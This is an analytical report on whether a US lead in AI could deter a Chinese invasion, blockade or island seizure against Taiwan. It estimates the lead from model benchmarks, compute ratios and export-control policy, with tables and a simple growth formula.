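# How large and lasting a US lead in AI would need to be to deter a Chinese operation against Taiwan

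## The claim, and the steps between an AI model and a deterred attack

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory. Beijing says it would prefer to unify peacefully but has never ruled out force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for the island. For decades, arguments about how to prevent a war there focused on ships, aircraft, missiles, trade and treaties. In the past few years, some AI executives, researchers and US officials have suggested that the United States might also prevent one with a lead in artificial intelligence so large that rivals would not dare to attack.

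### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Most of these people make the claim in general terms and mention Taiwan only as one application, if at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that countries with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) would hold "complete dominance" over countries without it. He expects billions of automated scientists to get through decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could give the advantage that a generation's lead in weapons once did. If progress is fast enough, he adds, a lead of only months might be sufficient. As an example of what such an advantage does in battle, he cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which he credits the US-led coalition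 with a technical edge of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the coalition's soldiers already had their more advanced weapons and had trained with them, whereas Aschenbrenner's one to three years is a lead in developing AI.

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this line as a leading case for racing to build superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his hope, from the same essay, for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union fell. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence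 of Technology*, Amodei wrote that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and he listed Taiwan, because of the cyberattacks on it, among the democracies whose defence deserves priority.

US officials use similar language. A January 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), the renamed Department of Defense, orders the armed forces to become an "AI-first" warfighting force and to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release. One of its seven lead projects is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Pete Hegseth, who signed the memo, does not explain what that means or mention China or Taiwan. The Air Force was more direct in April 2026, when its announcement *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* tied the strategies to "reestablishing deterrence through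 technological superiority". According to Fortune (2026), a manifesto co-written by Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, goes further and says that the atomic age is ending and that AI will be the foundation of the next era of deterrence.

None of these people says how large a lead would keep China from attacking Taiwan, and there seems to be no published estimate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) comes closest. It describes a future where American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression". But 12 to 24 months is the lead Anthropic thinks the US could obtain by 2028 if it tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese firms from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The figure isn't based on what would deter China, so it could be more than enough or far too small.

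Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) collects two of the main reasons for doubt: even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and China may expect to follow so closely that no large gap ever opens. Many of the experts Amadori and colleagues survey think AI will automate a great deal of work without giving any state weapons that let it prevail over all the others. A lead could also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state has a reason to strike first if it sees a rival nearing a decisive military advantage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, apply this argument to Taiwan, whose factories make virtually all of the chips behind the American lead. If Beijing feared that the lead was about to become insurmountable, taking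 or wrecking those factories would look more attractive, although they expect politics to remain the larger factor in China's decision.

Much of this dispute is about a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority so great that its holder could secure its aims against all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Preventing an invasion of Taiwan requires much less. The United States would have to make one operation across the Taiwan Strait likely to fail, but it would not need the ability to disarm China. The nuclear objection, which is strong against Aschenbrenner, is therefore weaker here. It still has some force, because any American president deciding whether to sink Chinese ships would have to take China's warheads into account. The objections about fast imitation and a frightened Beijing apply in full.

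### What China might do, and two ways to prevent it

In this report, a "Taiwan operation" means any large use of force by China to gain control of Taiwan. According to the Baker Institute (2024), Beijing mainly wants political control of the island with much of its industry intact, while limiting escalation and keeping outsiders from intervening. No single operation serves all of these aims equally well.

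An invasion is the most direct route to control and the hardest to carry out. The strait is roughly 130 to 180 km wide, and everything an army needs has to cross it by ship or aircraft, both in the assault and on every day of fighting that follows. In the ChinaTalk interview *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, Jared McKinney of the US Air War College drew a comparison with 1944, when American planners considered invading the island. They wanted three attackers for each of the 98,000 Japanese soldiers there, or close to 300,000 men, and decided against it. Taiwan now has 169,000 active troops. At the same ratio, China would need about half a million, and McKinney reckons that its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would have to land 50,000 a day. The three-to-one ratio is only a rule of thumb, and the PLA might manage with fewer if it first wrecked much of Taiwan's army from the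 air, but it would still need the shipping. Troopships are large and slow, gather in known ports, and have to make the trip repeatedly. A defender who can find and sink enough of them can stop the invasion without beating the PLA anywhere else.

In a blockade, there would be no invasion force crossing the strait to defeat. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and much of its food, and the PLA could try to choke that trade with warships, coast guard cutters, mines and missiles on the mainland. Beijing could tighten the blockade, relax it, or call it a customs inspection. The outcome would depend on whether enough cargo reached Taiwan month after month, with shipowners and insurers still willing to take the risk. Software that is very good at finding a hidden fleet would add little, because the blockading ships have no great need to hide. Washington might also have to fire the first shot to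 break the blockade.

The third possibility is that China seizes outlying islands. Taiwan holds several small islands within sight of the Chinese coast, including Kinmen and Matsu, and the PLA could probably take one before US forces could intervene. Deterrence would therefore have to come from China's fear of what would happen afterwards.

Deterrence by denial means persuading an opponent not to attack by making the attack likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Hinck, 2025) applies both terms to Taiwan. Denial is the ability of Taiwan and the United States to stop the PLA from landing on and occupying the island, while punishment includes military losses, disrupted trade and the hostility of other states.

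An AI lead could contribute most to deterrence by denial, because it could help locate ships, steer drones through jamming and keep military networks running under attack, all of which affect whether a Chinese crossing succeeds. It could also help with deterrence by punishment, since it could widen the range of cyberattacks that Washington can threaten. The threat to cut China off from American chips is weaker than it looks, because the United States already withholds the best ones and China therefore has less left to lose. The worst consequences for Beijing, such as lost trade or nuclear escalation, depend very little on which country has the better models.

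McKinney also separates two questions, whether the United States could stop an invasion and whether it would. Better AI directly affects the first, but it affects the second only indirectly, if it lowers the losses that a president expects. If Chinese leaders are convinced that the United States will not intervene, they have little reason to consider how good its AI is.

### From a model to a decision in Beijing

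For an AI lead to deter an attack, four things have to happen in order:

1. American developers have a model that is better at something useful in war.
2. US or Taiwanese forces have that ability in service, in quantity, before the PLA has its equal.
3. The ability lowers the chance that a Chinese operation in the strait succeeds.
4. China's leaders come to expect failure, and hold back because of it.

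At the first step, for example, the American lead may not extend to software that finds ships faster. Maven, the Palantir system that US forces use for targeting, has mostly relied on computer vision. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) describes computer vision as an older and narrower form of AI than the large language models behind most comparisons with China. A country could be a year behind in language models and still be as good at identifying a frigate in a satellite image.

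Even if the lead is real, the software has to run where the forces need it, which for a drone under jamming means on board. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard processors perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Bigger aircraft can carry bigger computers, but they cost more, so commanders can risk fewer of them.

At the third step, the software can work as intended and the fleet can get across anyway. The American air campaign in Iran offers some evidence here. Before Maven had computer vision, according to an intelligence official whom Steckler cites, US forces processed fewer than 100 targets a day. With it they reached 1,000, and after Anthropic's model Claude joined the system, 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war they struck more than 13,000 targets, which works out at about 340 a day. The two figures do not measure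 quite the same thing, but the distance between them suggests that finding targets was no longer what held the campaign back. Steckler's own verdict is that the extra speed did not bring strategic success. In the strait, the missing ingredient could be anti-ship missiles, or the PLA could fill the water with decoys. (An invasion fleet does suit this kind of software better than Iran did. Sinking enough of the fleet defeats the invasion, while no tally of destroyed targets settles a political quarrel with a large country.)

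The last step depends on what a few leaders in Beijing believe. If Washington keeps the software secret so that the PLA cannot prepare for it, those leaders do not know that their odds have worsened, and they attack as planned. Revealing the software lets PLA engineers start on a counter. Even leaders who believe in the software can turn to a blockade, or move before the US lead grows, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear. It is also very hard to confirm from outside that the software has deterred an attack. Peter Harris, who wrote an earlier study of Taiwan with McKinney, told ChinaTalk that you never really know what is deterring an adversary.

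### Months, compute and weapons in service

People who talk about "the lead" measure it in at least three ways, and the results need not agree.

The most common measure is the frontier lead (M), the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one. Anthropic estimates that the lead is at least several months. This measure is easy to understand, and outsiders can estimate it from public tests. However, it covers only the first of the four steps, and the advantage from each month of lead depends on how fast AI is improving. For example, a 12-month lead is a fourfold advantage if an ability doubles every six months, but a sixteenfold advantage if it doubles every three.

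The length of a lead also depends on where in the chain it is measured. The fielded lead (F) runs from the day US forces have a working AI-enabled capability in quantity to the day the PLA has its equal. The exclusive period (E) starts on the same day but ends as soon as the PLA either matches the capability or finds a way to counter it, so it is never longer than F. If the PLA takes a year less than US forces to put models to use, a one-year US lead at the frontier becomes a fielded lead of zero.

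A second measure is each country's share of compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Unlike a lead measured in months, it reflects how many copies of a model a country can run at once, and so how widely its forces, factories and laboratories can use it. It is a poor guide to who has the best single model, because a country with a small share can put much of it into one project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China has built competitive models under American chip controls because the controls constrain the whole ecosystem more than any individual training run. Compute share also includes chips that serve customers in commercial data centres, which contribute nothing in the Taiwan Strait unless somebody reassigns them.

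The third yardstick, the number of AI-enabled systems in service, is the most directly tied to combat. But a count leaves out the quality of the software, the stock of munitions, the training of the crews and any countermeasures the PLA has found. It is also a poor guide to the force either side will have in three years, which a lead in models or chips might give some indication of. Governments keep many of these numbers secret, so Beijing has to rely on its own estimate, which can deter or tempt it just as much if it is wrong.

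## How many months China is behind

Several groups estimated the US lead in frontier AI in 2026 at between just over one month and about eight months. Much of the variation comes from the tests and dates they chose, and some of the estimates are much more useful than others for judging deterrence.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Analysts measure the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and counting the time since an American model first scored that high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the latest large model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. It uses the Progress Index, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis puts older and newer models on a common scale. Kimi scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before 3 December 2026, so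 on the newest count China is about three months behind. Raschka compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones. This is currently the same as comparing China with the United States, unless a Chinese company has a better model that it keeps closed.

The size of the gap depends on the date chosen. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot launched the model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap grows by a day each day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops.

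These are all backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the United States passed China's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to match today's best American model. The two can differ widely because a backward-looking gap does not reflect how far the United States has advanced since passing that level. If an American company released a vastly better model tomorrow, the 93-day estimate would not change.

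Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind US models. Mythos didn't affect that estimate because Kimi K3 was far less capable. He extended the trend for the best Chinese models and expected China to match Mythos in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The steeper trends for two individual companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, implied a gap of a little under nine months.

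Deterrence depends more on the forward-looking gap, because a new American capability gives an advantage from the day it exists until China has it too. A backward-looking figure measures that period only if both countries advance at the same steady pace. But a forward-looking gap can only be forecast until China catches up. China has now closed one such gap, at least on the Progress Index. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher, so China needed at most 136 days, or four and a half months, to pass it. That is about half the wait scaling01 predicted for Mythos, which he rates only slightly above Fable 5. Part of the difference probably comes from his use of another index, on which Chinese models do worse.

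### The estimates for 2026

That other index, the Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, has the longest record. Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The index uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

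The scores come with wide margins of error. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, has a score of 144.6, a level OpenAI had reached seven and a half months earlier. But Epoch's confidence interval for it runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the bottom of that range the model was about ten months behind, and at the top just under five. (This is an illustration that treats the American scores as exact, which they aren't.)

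The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run the most careful tests of single models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. The table shows these results alongside those for the Kimi models.

| Chinese model | Date of comparison | Tests | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI's own selection | about 8 | CAISI |
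| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | DeepSeek's own selection | about 2 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI's own selection | about 6 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |

DeepSeek V4 Pro appears twice, with a gap of eight months based on CAISI's tests and two months based on the results DeepSeek published. CAISI tested the model in five fields, from hacking to mathematics, and gave each the same weight. Its figure is the better one because it committed to its list of tests before it had the results, and two of the tests were not public, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. DeepSeek's behaviour was not unusual. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared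 194 scores published by developers with independent results for the same models and tests. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, and American and Chinese companies did not differ significantly.

Both figures for Kimi K3 come from the same week and the same analyst, scaling01. He trusts the longer one, partly because 58 percent of the Intelligence Index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are highly visible skills that a company can train for directly. However, his score for Kimi K3 on Epoch's index was preliminary and based on a handful of benchmarks.

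Epoch does not seem to have published a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when Moonshot published its weights, and K3.1 Pro is almost exactly as far behind now. If the two indices still differ by as much as they did in July, K3.1 Pro is roughly four to five months behind on Epoch's index. A September Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a similar figure. Four to five months is probably the best estimate for late 2026, though anything from three to eight is defensible.

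The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on a stronger one's outputs. The nine-month figure describes a possible future gap, so quoting it as China's current lag is a misreading.

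### How 3 percent can equal eight months

Other estimates make the lead look negligible. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it had fallen to around 3 percent, another record low, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

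A small percentage gap between two models' scores can correspond to a long delay. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6 percent below Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index and was seven and a half months behind. The top score on the index was 154, and the American frontier had been rising by only about one point a month, so a 1 percent gap equaled about a month and a half.

Percentage gaps also depend on where a scale starts, so they mean very little on a scale like CAISI's, whose starting point is arbitrary. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so the Chinese model's score is 37 percent lower. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the order of the models and the point differences between them would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall to 20 percent.

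On tests that report the share of correct answers, zero does have a meaning, and the distortion comes from the top of the scale. In CAISI's method, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)).

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro multiply them by about 14. If the Chinese model solves a certain kind of task half the time, the formula gives the American model a success rate of 93 percent, a gap of 43 percentage points. On easy tasks, where the Chinese model already succeeds 97 percent of the time, the same difference in ability gives the American model 99.8 percent, a gap of less than three percentage points.

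DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems where GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one of the mathematics tests, 98 to 95, but scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench. An average that includes several saturated tests, on which the best models have little room left to improve, will show a tiny gap even if the models differ widely on other tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark eventually becomes saturated, because developers keep improving on it until it can no longer distinguish their models.

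The choice of benchmark can even change which country appears to be ahead. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios based its headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on that result. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 test vision or agent work and none tests hacking. In October, Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. A comparison with OpenAI alone on that index would have put China ahead. Yet by December, EconoTimes had the same model 11 to 12 points behind the index's leaders, or about a fifth below them. On the Progress Index, from the same testing firm, it trails by 8 percent.

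Nearly all of these figures leave out unreleased models, which biases them in China's favour. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch, so a gap measured from the launch date understates American developers' lead by six weeks. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true gap. The extra weeks would matter in a war over Taiwan only if the US armed forces also had access to the unreleased models.

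### What a month is worth

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that each month of lead represents. METR, a group that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a country seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 3.8 times as long (2^(7/3.6)). With a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate in early 2025, the same lead means tasks only twice as long.

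The best public models in METR's tests can now do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The models of a rival seven months behind on the same trend could do tasks of up to seven hours, or about one working day.

Chinese models may be further behind American ones in ability than they used to be, even though the gap in months has shrunk. A gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months is shorter than Epoch's seven-month average, but at the current pace it means American models can complete tasks 2.3 to 2.8 times as long, while seven months at the older pace meant tasks twice as long. This calculation assumes that Chinese models improve along the same curve as American ones, only later, and it relies on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks. Other abilities may be improving more slowly, and a month of lead in those would be worth less.

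### From test scores to military ability

Hacking is the military skill that public benchmarks come closest to testing, and both countries would use it in a war over Taiwan. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by British and American government testers in July 2026. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The gap was wider for the most serious kind of attack, in which the intruder can run any code on the target machine. The American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

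A model that was only one to five months behind on general indices could not do something that its rivals did about half the time. If a military operation depends on an ability like that, even a short lead may be enough to matter. But China sometimes lags less in hacking than it does overall. CAISI had put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber tests.

The second test in the joint assessment is less reassuring for the United States. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines that an attacker must get through in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven out of ten. An attacker may need only one success, and ten independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent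 chance of at least one. An attacker's odds would be worse against a real military network, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders included a route for the attacker to find.

No public test seems to compare the two countries on most of the other work that would decide a crossing, such as telling a troopship from a decoy in radar images or guiding a group of drones through jamming. Success at these tasks depends heavily on sensors and secret training data, and the PLA could have better data than the United States on the waters off its own coast. General benchmarks are a better guide to military work that resembles office work, such as writing software, summarising intelligence reports and planning supplies. A US lead of four or five months in public tests probably carries over to that work, provided American staff officers have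 the newer models on their networks.

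## How much lead an advantage in computing power buys

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. In a simple model of AI progress, that ratio gives a lead of about ten months, roughly twice the lead found in tests of actual AI systems. In the same model, a three-year lead would require the United States to have about 1,000 times China's computing power.

### Stock, yearly supply and the largest data centres

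Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power on paper. By this measure, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share is therefore 7.2 times China's.

Those shares count chips by location, and the gap looks wider by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a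 third of China's total AI compute.

The gap in new supply is larger still. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, or 26 times as many. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Only about 240,000 of this year's chips use Chinese-made stacks. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use foreign stacks that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese stacks alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

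Other forecasts are similar. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire expected Huawei to produce under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares Huawei with all American production and gets 1 to 2 percent for 2026, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute. These forecasts don't exactly compare the two countries, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei has Chinese competitors. But rated processing power overstates what Huawei's chips can do in practice, because its software is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

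This year's supply becomes part of next year's stock, so the ratio of 7.2 should rise if China has to rely on its own factories. A war could stop that rise by closing Taiwan's chip factories, which would leave both countries largely dependent on the chips they had already installed.

The size of the largest single sites matters too, because training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

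### From a ratio to months

What counts for AI progress is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year in both countries, and that the United States always has *R* times as much as China. China reaches today's American level after *t* years, when *g*^*t* = *R*. So

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

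If *g* is 10, a tenfold advantage gives a 12-month lead, and each further doubling of *R* adds 3.6 months. Each extra year of lead requires multiplying *R* by ten. A 36-month lead therefore needs *R* = 1,000, or 99.9 percent of the two countries' combined compute. The United States now has about 88 percent.

The best current estimate of *g* is close to ten. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The evidence on algorithms is thinner. *Compute & Hardware*, an online summary of other people's data, cites Epoch's estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives 9.3. If we instead use McGuire's figure for growth in the compute used by the largest training runs, which is 4.2-fold a year since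 2018, *g* is 12.

The uncertainty is wide, mostly because the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency could be anywhere from five to 14 months. Hardware growth may also have slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has risen only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The slowest of these rates combine to a *g* of about 4.5 and the fastest to about 22. The table shows the lead in months for each of the ratios above, as an illustration and not a forecast.

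| Basis of comparison | *R* | *g* = 4.5 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock, US and China | 7.2 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| 2026 output, Nvidia and Huawei | 26 | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| The same, if Huawei has only Chinese-made fast memory | 100 | 37 | 24 | 18 |
| Hypothetical | 1,000 | 55 | 36 | 27 |

Faster progress shortens the lead in months but doesn't change the ratio of American to Chinese effective compute. With *g* at 22, China catches up with today's American models in eight months instead of ten, but at any given time it still has a seventh of the effective compute. Slower progress is therefore better if the lead must last long enough for armed forces to use it, but makes no difference if only the ratio on the day of a battle matters.

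### Why the measured lead is shorter

For the installed stock of computing power, the formula gives a lead of ten months, but the best estimate from model tests is four to five. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the model lead at six to nine months and the compute ratio at roughly seven, and the formula overestimates the lead on those figures too. With *g* at 10, a lag of four and a half months corresponds to a compute ratio of only 2.4.

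The assumption most likely to be wrong is that each country puts the same share of its compute into its best model. Much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the American laboratories' compute is split among several rivals with many customers to serve. If the leading Chinese developer used three times as large a share of its country's compute as the leading American one, that alone would cut the ratio from 7.2 to 2.4. There is no good public figure for these shares. Distillation would have a similar effect, since it gives Chinese developers some of the results of American compute without the chips.

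The formula also assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms. If China gets each improvement *d* years late, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year, the lag becomes

*t* = (ln *R* + *d* ln *a*) / ln *g*.

If *a* is 2.8, a six-month delay in algorithms adds 2.7 months to the predicted lag, which brings it to 13 months and widens the mismatch. Algorithms alone could explain a lag of four and a half months only if China's were about a year ahead of America's. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in algorithmic innovation, but a full year's lead seems unlikely.

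Finally, effective compute may grow at different rates in the two countries. If it grows tenfold a year in the United States and sixfold in China, and the United States passed China's present level ten months ago, China will need 13 months to reach the present American level. Tests that measure how long ago the United States reached China's present level would show only the ten-month gap. This is one way chip controls could be working better than the benchmark gap suggests.

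### What chip controls are worth

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced an exception for Nvidia's H200, a chip from the previous generation (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). The following month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began reviewing them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A 25 percent tariff took effect the same day, and it would presumably apply to the chips when they entered the United States for a required laboratory test. Reviewers must also refuse any sale that would divert chips from American customers, according to IFP.

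Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argued that the H200s would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of training compute in the short term. The formula gives a rough idea of how much. McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, IFP explains, and differs mainly in its memory, so these would be about three million H100-equivalents. Epoch's smuggling estimates imply that China had around two million at the end of 2025, and Huawei is adding 0.9 million this year. The sales would therefore double China's stock, halve *R*, and cost the United States about 3.6 months of lead. (This uses McGuire's scenario, not a count of deliveries. Beijing might also turn the chips away, as it did with the weaker H20, though McGuire thinks that was a bargaining tactic.)

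Later changes in 2026 tightened export controls. In May, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*. Chinese companies could still rent chips from other companies. Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Singapore-based Megaspeed sells them computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. China's 10 percent share excludes these rented chips because it counts only chips inside the country.

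In November BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap, effective 19 November. Data centres now need a licence for advanced American chips if they use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

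How much this adds to the lead depends on how much compute Chinese developers were renting. If they rented a fifth of all the compute they used, losing every rented chip would raise *R* by a quarter and add 1.2 months. By the same arithmetic, if smuggling really supplied a third of China's stock, stopping all of it from the start would have added about two months. These gains are useful, but adding a year would take many such measures.

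Removing the export controls would not make the two countries equal, either. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. He attributes the gap to both the controls and a shortage of capital. McGuire thinks Chinese companies' spending is low mainly because they can't get the chips. If so, removing the controls would increase it.

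The largest lead that current forecasts support is about two years. For that, the US stock of compute would have to be 100 times China's, the ratio Epoch forecasts for supply if Huawei has only Chinese-made fast memory. Reaching that ratio would take years because China keeps the chips it already has. If the actual lead stays at half of what the formula predicts, it would be about one year. The opportunity may not last long, since in Epoch's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 12 times its likely output in 2028. US policy on export controls is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between trading the controls away in a deal with China and enforcing them much harder, and predicts something in between.

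### Why the leader cannot keep what it has already reached

Better algorithms help the leader and the follower in different ways, which Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Through the access effect, any given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more countries and companies can reach it. Through the performance effect, everyone gets more out of the compute they have, and whoever has the most tends to reach new capabilities first.

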